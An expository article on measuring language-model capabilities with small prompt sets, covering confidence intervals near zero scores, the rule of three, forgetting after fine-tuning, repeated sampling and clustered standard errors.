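# Small-Sample Capability Evaluation of Language Models: Uncertainty, Floor Scores, and Decline versus Collapse after Fine-Tuning

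## What does a small prompt set measure?

A capability evaluation tests what a language model can do. A researcher gives the model a set of prompts with known answers, scores the responses and reports the average. Developers run these tests to compare models and to look for dangerous skills. They also run them after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, to check whether the model can still do other tasks. These checks often use only a few dozen prompts, yet people may conclude from them that the model has kept an ability or lost it entirely.

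### From prompt to score

A test consists of items, each of which is a prompt with a rule for scoring the answer. For example, an item might ask how many minutes a train journey lasts if the train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45. The evaluation software puts the question into a template, perhaps with an instruction to end with a number, and sends it to the model. The model generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A small program then extracts the answer, for instance by taking the last number in the response, and compares it with the reference answer, 155. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The test score is the average over all items, so 15 matches out of 20 give 75%.

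A model that replies "two hours and thirty-five minutes" has done the sum correctly but still gets 0 from this program. Such rules are common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 published benchmarks (standard test sets) and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching and 21.1% required a specific output format, which can itself be hard for a model to produce. When no program can check an answer, evaluators often have a second language model grade it, which adds the grader's own errors. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network for AI measurement, advises evaluators to read the transcripts as well as the averages, because an average can hide formatting errors and misread instructions.

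### Score, true accuracy and ability

Nobody cares much about twenty particular prompts. They matter as a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. True accuracy is the share the model would get right over that whole population. In Miller's notation, the score on item *i* is

s_i = x_i + ε_i

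where x_i is the average the model would reach on that item if it answered over and over, and ε_i is the luck of the one answer it gave. If a model solves an item seven times in ten, x_i is 0.7, and the luck is +0.3 when it happens to succeed and −0.7 when it happens to fail. The test score averages s_i over the items in the test; true accuracy averages x_i over the population. The two can differ because the test holds only some of the possible items, and because the model answered each of them only once.

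*New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance across the broader universe of similar questions). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy must also account for the uncertainty from which questions were selected.

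Most tests don't meet the assumption that their items are random draws. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 17.1% of benchmarks used any random sampling, and 12.3% took all their items from data that was easy to get. Their example is AIME, an American school mathematics competition. It bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a score on them would not predict performance on larger numbers. Twenty prompts written by a researcher represent whatever population that researcher had in mind, which may be hard to define afterwards.

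A model's true accuracy on a benchmark can still differ from its ability. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, but it records exact matches on short answers. The thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities. NAAIMES warns that testing under default settings can miss capabilities that a model has but does not display, and that a wrongly configured chat template (the markup that separates the user's words from the model's) can change the model's behaviour in ways that are hard to spot in an average. Adding items brings the score closer to true accuracy but does not close the gap between true accuracy and ability, because a template that spoils the answers will spoil them on the added items too.

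### Fine-tuning and what it can damage

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numbers that developers set during pre-training on a very broad body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower set of examples, such as medical questions with good answers. Each step adjusts the weights slightly to make the example answers more probable. If the examples cover only the target task, the training does not reward the model for staying good at anything else, even though all its abilities depend on the same weights.

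*Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) defines degradation as a rise in performance on the target task accompanied by a fall of more than a tolerance ε on general data. Someone has to choose ε, and a small test may be unable to detect a fall of that size. The paper explains the damage geometrically. A model represents far more features (roughly, meaningful properties of a text) than its internal state has dimensions, so features must share dimensions. This works while features rarely occur together. Narrow training data makes some of them occur together constantly, and the directions that represent them merge. On unrelated prompts, the overlap can then push the internal state across a boundary, so that a wrong token scores highest.

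Some evidence from experiments on fairly small models supports this. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, found that fine-tuning on one task generally lowered performance on a dissimilar one, and more so when the two tasks relied on more of the same internal components. Freezing the shared components during training recovered part of the lost performance. Forgetting also seems to depend on the stage of training. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives a limit on the forgetting that each training step can cause. With a constant learning rate (the setting that scales each step), that limit is usually highest early on, when the model is still far from its target.

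Many people fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) describes as the dominant parameter-efficient method. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the model computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction BA of rank 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million (0.8%).

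Some results suggest that LoRA, which makes only a small correction to the model's weights, causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports average forgetting of 19.9% under full fine-tuning and 0.6% under LoRA in BERT-base, an older and much smaller model. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports that after long training on code, LoRA models scored 0.617 on a measure of retained abilities, against 0.545 for full fine-tuning. For mathematics, where LoRA used a high-rank correction, the scores were nearly equal (0.616 against 0.613).

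A good part of LoRA's protection against forgetting probably comes from learning less, as the title of the 2024 paper hints. In the BERT experiment, LoRA also ended with lower average accuracy over all the tasks, 59.5% against 64.5%. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared the two methods at equal learning. On medical exam questions, full fine-tuning gained 191 items and forgot 264, while LoRA gained 193 and forgot 286. Learning less doesn't explain every case, however. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) reports large drops on two coding benchmarks under LoRA, worse than under full fine-tuning, so models trained with an adapter still need to be tested.

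### Why the tests stay small

Good test items take a lot of skilled work to produce. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys checked, at an estimated cost of $2 million. More than 60 mathematicians worked on FrontierMath, which at the time had around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. As of 2025, the paper also lists 15 problems for AIME, an average of 55 per task for LiveBench, and 75 competitions for MLE-Bench.

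MLE-Bench also shows why tests of agents (models that use tools over many steps) have few items. Each item is a whole machine-learning competition, and a single attempt can take hours.

A researcher who wants to know when a model lost an ability during fine-tuning has to test many checkpoints, the copies of the model saved along the way. Testing 40 checkpoints on five abilities takes 200,000 responses with 1,000 items per ability, but only 4,000 with 20. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024), which altered facts inside models one after another, used 200 test examples per task and counted forgotten facts only after every tenth edit, to save computation. Evaluators who adjust their prompts have even fewer items for the final measurement if they follow NAAIMES, which recommends holding back a separate portion for it, typically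 20–30% of the items. For a set of 100, that is 20 to 30 items.

For example, *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) used an adapter to train 0.5% of a model's parameters. After fine-tuning, the score fell from 92.0% to 90.5% on 200 problems from GSM8K and from 63.4% to 62.8% on the 164 problems of HumanEval, a coding test. These are net losses of three problems and one problem. On the 9,183 questions of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the score fell by 2.6 points, or about 240 questions. The paper concludes that its method "effectively prevents catastrophic forgetting". Most of the evidence for that conclusion comes from MMLU, which also shows the largest loss.

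### Fifteen, twelve, zero

Suppose a researcher has a base model and two fine-tuned versions of it, and tests all three on the same 20 free-form prompts. The base model gets 15 right, version A gets 12 and version B gets 0. At least five explanations could lie behind either fall:

- Chance. True accuracy has not changed, and the model was unlucky with these items or these answers.
- Partial loss. The model now fails on some prompts of this kind that it used to solve.
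- Broken output. The model produces loops, gibberish or empty replies, and the scorer finds no answer to mark.
- Lost access. The knowledge is still in the weights, but the ordinary prompt no longer brings it out.
- Erased knowledge. There is nothing left to bring out.

Chance could explain version A's lower score. A model with a true accuracy of 75% would get 12 or fewer out of 20 about one time in ten, and the 75% is only an estimate from 20 items. The totals also don't show how many items changed in each direction. Version A may have lost three items and gained none, or lost eight and gained five. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon (2025) counts items that go from right to wrong, which is forgetting, separately from items that go from wrong to right, because the gains can cancel the forgetting in the average.

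If version B's true accuracy were 75%, the probability of 20 independent failures would be 0.25 to the power of 20, about one in a trillion. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation, but the others remain possible, alone or in combination. The 20 failures may share a single cause, so they may not be 20 separate pieces of evidence that the model has lost the knowledge. For example, if version B now ends every reply before it reaches an answer, it will score 0 even on the subjects where its knowledge is strongest.

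### Decline, collapse and "model collapse"

A test's floor score is the lowest score its scoring method tends to give, which is zero for this test. On multiple-choice items with k options, the floor is about 1/k, the fraction a model would get right on average by guessing. With four options, a model with no relevant knowledge should get about 5 of 20. A score of 0 on those 20 items would be suspicious, since guessing produces it only about three times in a thousand.

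In a gradual decline, the model loses more capability as training continues, but it still answers coherently and gets most of the easy items right. In a collapse, scores fall to or near the floor on items of every difficulty, usually within a short stretch of training. Identifying either one requires scores from several points in training and on items of varying difficulty, so a single final score of 0 out of 20 is not enough. The usual term in the literature, "catastrophic forgetting", does not reliably distinguish the two, because researchers use it for modest losses as well as total ones.

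Gupta and colleagues saw both gradual decline and sudden collapse in one experiment. As they repeatedly edited a model with a method called ROME, it slowly forgot earlier edits and got worse at ordinary language tasks. Then, somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, a single update left it almost unusable. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traced the sudden collapse to the method's original code, and a re-implementation went through 5,000 edits without it. A collapse can also be temporary. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned speech-recognition models whose errors rose sharply within the first few updates and, in several runs, soon came back down.

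*Rebuilding ROME* uses "model collapse" to mean the sudden failure of an edited model. The phrase far more often refers to the decay of models trained on text that earlier models produced, as in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of this second sense, some of which conflict. One definition counts any rise in the model's error on real data as collapse, while another requires the error to grow without limit from one generation of models to the next.

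## How uncertain is a score from 20 or 100 prompts?

A model with a true accuracy of 75% gets exactly 15 of 20 items right in only about one test out of five. In about four tests out of five, it gets between 13 and 17 right. An evaluator who sees a single score of 15 must therefore infer which true accuracies could plausibly have produced it. A confidence interval is a range of such values, but few evaluators report one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which gave any statistics.

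### The standard error and the usual interval

Call the true accuracy θ and the score p. On each item the model scores 1 with probability θ and 0 with probability 1 − θ. The variance of that result, which is its average squared distance from θ, is

θ(1 − θ)² + (1 − θ)θ² = θ(1 − θ)

If the N items are independent, their variances add up, so the number of right answers has variance Nθ(1 − θ). Dividing the count by N to get the score divides the variance by N², which leaves θ(1 − θ)/N. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the true accuracy. Since nobody knows θ, the usual formula puts the score in its place:

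SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

The average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve, by the central limit theorem (CLT). About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors (SE) of its centre, so the usual 95% interval, called the Wald interval, is p ± 1.96 × SE.

The base model's score of 15 out of 20 has a standard error of 9.7 points and an interval from 56% to 94%. Version A's score of 12 out of 20 has an interval from 39% to 81%. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it requires four times as many items.

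The derivation assumes that items are independent. Results that share a prompt or a passage carry less information than the same number of independent results. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), accounting for such groups widened the intervals by a median factor of 4.1. The formula is also meant for estimating accuracy on the wider population of prompts. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* reports that its intervals are too wide for accuracy on one fixed set of questions. If only these 20 prompts matter and the model always answers them the same way, a score of 15 out of 20 is exact.

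The "95%" means that if a researcher repeated the evaluation many times with fresh sets of 20 items and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true accuracy. The percentage that actually contain it is the method's coverage. A nominal 95% interval with 80% coverage misses the true accuracy 20% of the time instead of 5%.

### Zero width at zero

Version B got 0 of 20. Its standard error is √(0 × 1/20) = 0, so the usual interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, twenty failures would prove that the model fails on every prompt of this kind. A score of 20 out of 20 gives an equally absurd interval, from 100% to 100%.

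For scores near 0% or 100%, the formula can also give intervals that include impossible scores. For 19 of 20, it gives 85% to 105%. With 20 items, this happens whenever the model gets one to three items right, or one to three wrong.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults in real results. One of their examples is a 20-question LangChain test in which a model must spell out given strings using 26 tools, each of which types one letter. The usual intervals for the models tested, which included versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, either had zero width or extended beyond the range of possible scores. The same happened with newer models on the 15 problems of a 2025 AIME exam.

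These oddities are easy to spot, and an evaluator could just cut the interval off at 100%. It is harder to notice that the interval contains the true accuracy less often than its nominal level implies. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 95% and the test has 20 items. The model gets all 20 right 36% of the time, and the usual interval then shrinks to a single point at 100%, which excludes the true accuracy. The interval also misses in the rare cases when the model does unusually badly, so the nominal 95% interval has a coverage of 64%.

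Some evaluators replace 1.96 with a value from Student's t-distribution, which is 2.09 for 20 items, but when the standard error is zero, the margin of error is still zero. The bootstrap also fails at scores of 0% and 100%. It draws many new samples of 20 from the 20 observed results, with replacement, and measures how much their averages vary. When all 20 results are zeros, every new sample is all zeros too, so the averages don't vary.

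### Three intervals that work with few items

The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but computes the standard error differently. The usual method measures the spread at the observed score. Wilson's asks of each candidate θ whether the score lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, using the spread that this θ would produce:

|p − θ| ≤ z√(θ(1 − θ)/N), with z = 1.96

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in θ, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

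[p + z²/2N ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)] / (1 + z²/N)

The centre of this interval is the score the model would get with about four more items, half of them answered correctly. For 20 items, this moves a score of 75% towards 50%, to 71%. At p = 0, the lower end is 0 and the upper end is z²/(N + z²), which for 20 items is 3.84/23.84, or 16%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval does without the bell curve and uses exact binomial probabilities. If the model got k items right, the lower end L and the upper end U solve

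P(k or more right, if θ = L) = 2.5%

P(k or fewer right, if θ = U) = 2.5%

For 15 correct answers out of 20, L is 51% and U is 91%. A model with a true accuracy of 51% would get 15 or more right one time in forty, and a model with a true accuracy of 91% would get 15 or fewer right equally rarely. When k is 0, L is set to 0, and when k is N, U is set to 1. The method guarantees at least 95% coverage, but its intervals are usually wider than 95% coverage requires.

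The third interval is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which accuracies were plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the updated distribution after k right answers out of N is

θ ~ Beta(1 + k, 1 + N − k)

This is a curve over possible accuracies θ, with height proportional to θᵏ(1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. The interval runs from the curve's 2.5th percentile to its 97.5th. Statisticians call this a credible interval because it has a different meaning. Given the prior, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying inside it.

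| Method | Base model, 15 of 20 | Version A, 12 of 20 | Version B, 0 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual (Wald) | 56–94% | 39–81% | 0–0% |
| Wilson | 53–89% | 39–78% | 0–16% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 51–91% | 36–81% | 0–17% |
| Beta-Bernoulli, uniform prior | 53–89% | 38–78% | 0.1–16% |

For the base model, the usual interval is slightly wider than Wilson's, but its main problem is that it extends too far towards 100%. Under all four methods, a base model that gets 15 of 20 right could have a true accuracy only slightly above 50%, or close to 90%. Version A's range overlaps most of the base model's, although a proper comparison has to use the answers to each item. Only version B's range is narrow, and even there a true accuracy of 10% is still quite possible.

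### No successes: the rule of three

There is a shortcut for a score of zero. If the true accuracy is θ, the probability of N failures in a row is (1 − θ)ᴺ. The largest θ for which this probability is still at least 5% solves

(1 − θ)ᴺ = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ, so if a model fails all N items, the 95% upper limit on its true accuracy is about 3/N.

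For version B, the approximation gives 3/20, or 15%, compared with an exact value of 13.9%. The approximation is conservative, and the gap shrinks quickly as the number of items grows. With ten items it gives 30% compared with an exact 26%, and with 100 items it gives 3.0% compared with 2.95%.

Clopper-Pearson gives an upper limit of 16.8% for the same 20 failures because it allows only 2.5% of error at the upper end. It reserves the other 2.5% for the lower end, where a score of zero leaves no room for error because the lower limit is 0% and the true rate can't be below that. The matching shortcut is 3.7/N. Either upper limit is defensible if the evaluator says which one it is and chooses it before seeing the score.

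Showing that a model has almost entirely lost an ability takes far more prompts than showing that it has lost most of it. Twenty failures in a row put the true accuracy below about 15%, but it takes about 300 to put it below 1%. A model that still solves one prompt in twenty scores 0 of 20 more than a third of the time, so a score of zero may also occur late in a gradual decline.

*Not the Same Protector* (2026), which recorded how often models displayed certain protective behaviours, reports floor scores carefully. It had 30 responses in each condition, and many behaviours appeared in none of them or in all 30. The paper gives Wilson intervals of 0–11.4% for 0 out of 30 and 88.6–100% for 30 out of 30. It also notes that these intervals do not support conclusions about other scenarios, because every response was to a single vignette.

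### Measuring coverage by simulation

Nobody knows a real model's true accuracy, so Bowyer and colleagues used simulated test results to check how often intervals contain it. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each one, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes, N = 3, 10, 30 and 100. They ran the experiment five times with different random seeds. On every dataset, they computed several kinds of interval at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, and they counted how often each contained the accuracy that had generated the data.

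With 100 items, the usual 95% intervals missed the true accuracy 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. The paper calls the poor coverage "a fairly catastrophic failure", which seems strong for 100 items, but coverage was worse on the smaller datasets. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true accuracy less often than they should. The Wilson and Beta-Bernoulli intervals stayed close to their nominal coverage at all four sizes, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

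The Beta-Bernoulli interval did well in this experiment partly because the simulation drew its accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes. Under that condition, a 95% credible interval has an average coverage of 95% by construction, an advantage the Wilson interval did not have.

Arawjo instead chose twelve fixed accuracies between 2% and 98% and simulated 2,000 datasets for each combination of accuracy and sample size. The usual interval's average coverage was 69% with 15 items and 91% with 100, while the Wilson interval's average stayed between about 95% and 96%. The lowest coverage for any combination was 17% for the usual interval, 81% for the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, 91% for Wilson and 95% for Clopper-Pearson.

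Seven of those twelve accuracies lie within ten points of 0% or 100%, where the usual interval performs worst. When Arawjo instead drew small samples from the results of real models on real benchmarks, the usual interval did better, with coverage of 85% at 15 items and 95% at 100. Its coverage therefore depends on how often the true accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. Someone testing for collapse expects to find such accuracies, so the lower coverage found with the twelve accuracies is probably more relevant.

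The Wilson interval is the best default for a single score. Arawjo recommends it and advises strongly against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or the Bayesian interval. A researcher who needs guaranteed coverage, for example before declaring that a dangerous skill is absent, has a reason to use the wider Clopper-Pearson interval. Below 15 items, Arawjo's software reports no statistics, a cutoff the paper bases only loosely on its simulations.

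### The case for the usual interval

Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the central limit theorem and reporting it in brackets beneath each score, along with the number of questions. He considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. The central limit theorem method works for any score with a finite variance, including partial credit, whereas the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson formulas apply only to right-or-wrong items. It also extends easily to grouped questions and to differences between two models.

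Miller assumes a large number of questions, and he arrives at about 1,000 in his worked example of planning a comparison. Bowyer and colleagues accept the method for benchmarks with thousands of items. The choice of interval hardly matters with that many items. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with 300 positives among 2,000 texts, for which the usual interval is 13.4% to 16.6% and Wilson's formula gives 13.5% to 16.6%.

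The remaining dispute is mostly over which interval to use by default for intermediate sample sizes. Bowyer and colleagues refuse to name a sample size above which the usual interval becomes safe, because that threshold depends on the context and is hard to determine in advance. They see little reason to risk using the usual interval, since the alternatives take a line or two of code and perform no worse on large samples.

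That argument is especially strong for fine-tuned models that may have collapsed. A thousand items are enough for the usual formula when the score is 80%, but if the model gets none of them right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, and if it gets one to three right, the lower end of the interval is negative.

### What a uniform prior assumes

Under the uniform prior, a true accuracy between 0% and 10% is as likely, before the test, as one between 70% and 80%. The prior affects the estimate in the same way as adding one right and one wrong answer to the results. The average of the updated distribution is (k + 1)/(N + 2), so 15 of 20 becomes 16/22, or 73%, and 0 of 20 becomes 1/22, or 4.5%. With hundreds of items, the two extra answers make little difference.

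Bowyer and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption is wrong by generating data from accuracies concentrated around 50%, 83% or 17% while still computing intervals with the uniform prior. The intervals were too wide in small samples, but the problem faded fairly quickly as the number of items grew. Being too wide is the safer error, but intervals can also miss the true accuracy too often. If the true accuracy is 2% and the test has ten items, a single right answer puts the interval's lower end at 2.3%, above the true value. The model gets at least one item right about 18% of the time, so coverage is only 82%.

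The prior also misleads when it leaves out something the evaluator knows. On four-option multiple choice, for example, it puts a quarter of its probability on accuracies below the 25% floor, which would mean the model does worse than guessing.

The treatment of zero matters more when a model may have collapsed. A uniform prior gives no weight to a true accuracy of exactly zero, and an interval between two percentiles always excludes zero, however many prompts the model fails, which is why version B's interval in the table starts at 0.1%. But if version B produces only gibberish, its true accuracy could well be exactly zero. For version B, an interval made of the most probable values (the highest-density interval) includes zero, running from 0% to 13%.

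With so few items, the uniform prior has the advantage of not depending on the base model's score of 15 out of 20. Suppose the researcher instead used the base model's updated distribution, Beta(16, 6), as the prior for version B. After 20 failures out of 20, it would become Beta(16, 26), which has an average of 38%. A complete failure would look like a moderate loss, because using this prior amounts to assuming that fine-tuning changes little.

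### How fast the interval narrows

The table gives the width of the 95% Wilson interval, in percentage points, for three scores. When the score is zero, the width is also the upper limit on the true accuracy. The last column shows the rule of three for comparison.

| Items (N) | Width at a score of 50% | Width at a score of 80% | Width at a score of 0% | Rule of three, 3/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
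| 10 | 52.7 | 45.3 | 27.8 | 30 |
| 20 | 40.1 | 33.5 | 16.1 | 15 |
| 50 | 26.7 | 21.8 | 7.1 | 6 |
| 100 | 19.2 | 15.5 | 3.7 | 3 |
| 300 | 11.2 | 9.0 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

For scores in the middle of the scale, the width of the interval shrinks with the square root of N. Going from 20 to 100 items cuts it roughly in half, and at 100 items the interval for a score of 80% still runs from 71% to 87%. For a score of zero, the width shrinks almost in proportion to N, so the same increase in items lowers the upper limit from 16% to under 4%. Small tests are therefore much better at establishing that a model fails nearly all of the time than at measuring how much of an ability it has kept.

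## Can repeated sampling make up for too few prompts?

New test prompts are expensive, but rerunning an existing one costs very little. An evaluator with 20 prompts can run each one 50 times and have 1,000 answers in a day. The extra answers make the score more precise, but usually by far less than the same number of new prompts would.

### Data noise and prediction noise

A different set of 20 prompts would have included some easier and some harder ones, and the score would have been different. This variation is data noise. The model might also have answered the same 20 prompts differently on another try, and that variation is prediction noise.

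With x_i again standing for the model's long-run average on item *i*, the law of total variance splits the variance of one result into the two kinds of noise:

Var(s) = Var(x) + E[σ_i²]

Var(x), the data variance, measures how much the model's chance of success differs from prompt to prompt. σ_i² is the variance of the model's results over repeated attempts at prompt *i*, and E[σ_i²], the prediction variance, is the average of σ_i² over all prompts. When answers are scored right or wrong, σ_i² equals x_i(1 − x_i), which is largest when the model solves the prompt half the time and zero when it always or never solves it.

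If the test has n items and the model answers each of them m times, the variance of the score is

Var(score) = Var(x)/n + E[σ_i²]/(nm)

Adding items reduces both kinds of noise, but adding answers per item reduces only the prediction noise. Even with unlimited answers per item, a variance of Var(x)/n remains.

Miller considers a case where the x_i are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ_i²] is 1/6. Compared with one answer per item, two answers cut the total variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. He advises choosing m, the number of answers per item, large enough that E[σ_i²]/m is much smaller than Var(x), since further answers then have little effect.

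Two tests with the same average score can differ greatly in how much of their noise comes from the choice of questions and how much from variation in repeated answers to the same question. NIST compared two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One task was solving word problems about small tables, and the other was judging whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the logic task, scores differed less between questions, and answers to the same question varied more. Repeated sampling would therefore help more on the logic task.

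### Eight prompts asked a hundred times

Suppose one evaluator collects 800 answers by asking 8 prompts 100 times each, and another collects 800 by asking 800 different prompts once each. The table gives the standard error of the score, in percentage points, for a model with a true accuracy of 50%, under three assumptions about how the prompts differ.

| How the prompts differ | 8 prompts, once each | 8 prompts, 100 times each | 800 prompts, once each |
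|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard (every x_i is 0.5) | 17.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Spread evenly from impossible to certain | 17.7 | 10.3 | 1.8 |
| Half always solved, half never | 17.7 | 17.7 | 1.8 |

The 800 answers to eight prompts are as informative as single answers to 800 prompts only if all the prompts are equally hard for the model, which is hardly ever true. If the model solves each prompt either every time or never, 99 of every 100 answers add nothing. If its success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the 800 answers are about as informative as single answers to 24 different prompts, and asking each of the eight prompts a million times would still leave that figure at about 24.

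An evaluator who enters all 800 answers into the usual formula gets a margin of ±3.5 points. In the evenly spread case, the correct margin is about ±20 points, or ±24 with the t-distribution's multiplier for eight values. Miller warns against pooling answers this way because answers to the same question are not independent. The remedy is to average the answers to each prompt, then compute the standard error from the eight averages.

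### How large each kind of noise is

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured both kinds of noise using millions of answers and more than 100,000 pairs of models. The method starts from a table with one row per question and one column per answer. The variance within each row, averaged over the rows, gives the prediction variance. With five answers per question, the variance of the row averages still includes a fifth of the prediction variance, and subtracting that fifth gives the data variance. In a check with five answers per question on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, skipping this correction produced errors of about 70% in the data variance, regardless of the number of questions used.

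Many evaluators run the whole test several times and report the standard deviation of the scores. This measures only prediction noise, and measures it imprecisely. In Wang's example of 100 questions and five runs, this estimate of the noise had about 500 times the variance of an estimate computed question by question.

Leaving out data noise can also make models appear to differ when the evidence doesn't support it. The published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents on 89 command-line tasks, include only the variation between reruns of the same tasks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recomputed them for 17 models to include variation from the choice of tasks and of the software around the model. The published intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of adjacent models on the leaderboard, and the recomputed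 ones separated none.

Wang's main finding is that prediction noise is typically larger than data noise. On MATH500, with about 1,000 answers per question from each model, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. On the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the ratio was about a sixth for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. These ratios apply to the difference between two models' scores on the same questions, where much of the variation in difficulty cancels out, and not to a single model's score.

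Repeated sampling helps less with a single score. Wang found that when a model has an average accuracy of p, its accuracies on individual questions roughly follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which puts most questions near 0 or 1. Its variance is p(1 − p)/2, half of the total variance p(1 − p). If this pattern holds, data noise and prediction noise are equally large, and even unlimited repetition lowers the standard error by only 29%. For the base model that got 15 of 20 prompts right, the standard error would fall from 9.7 points to 6.8.

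The balance also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found mostly prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and mostly data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Miller's evenly spread example, applied to true-or-false questions, shows why. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so every x_i becomes 0 or 1. The prediction variance disappears, but the data variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total is unchanged. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. If the answer is a single token, the evaluator can instead use the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. This gives x_i directly and removes the prediction noise without repeated sampling.

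### Questions that belong together

Different prompts can also overlap in what they test. Four questions about one passage tend to succeed or fail together if the model misreads the passage, and so do four paraphrases of one question. Such a group is a cluster, and Miller's clustered standard error allows for it:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, s_{i,c} is the result on question *i* in cluster *c*, and s̄ is the overall score. For every pair of questions in the same cluster, the sum adds the product of their results' differences from the overall score. If both results are above the overall score, or both below, the product is positive and the standard error grows.

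Suppose the base model's 20 prompts are four questions on each of five passages, and its 15 right answers are distributed 4, 4, 4, 3 and 0. The ordinary standard error is 9.7 points and the clustered one is 17.3. Most of the increase comes from the passage where the model got all four questions wrong, which looks more like one failure than four.

Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on real tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems translated into several languages, and only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H.

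A simpler formula helps with planning. If every cluster has V questions and the correlation between results in the same cluster is ρ, clustering multiplies the variance by about

1 + (V − 1)ρ

Repeated answers to one prompt also form a cluster. In the evenly spread case, ρ is 1/3, so with 100 answers per prompt the variance is 34 times what it would be if all 800 answers were independent. The 800 answers are therefore equivalent to about 24 independent ones (800/34), the same figure as before.

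Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each grade-school word problem from a template. A small mathematics model answered 100 problems, 16 times each. The standard deviation of the score over repeated draws was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The ordinary 95% intervals were about as wide in both cases, so their coverage fell from 99% with 100 templates to 51% with ten. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, which means that 100 problems from ten templates give about as much information as 13 unrelated problems. Twenty prompts made by changing the numbers in two or three problems therefore give much less information than twenty unrelated prompts.

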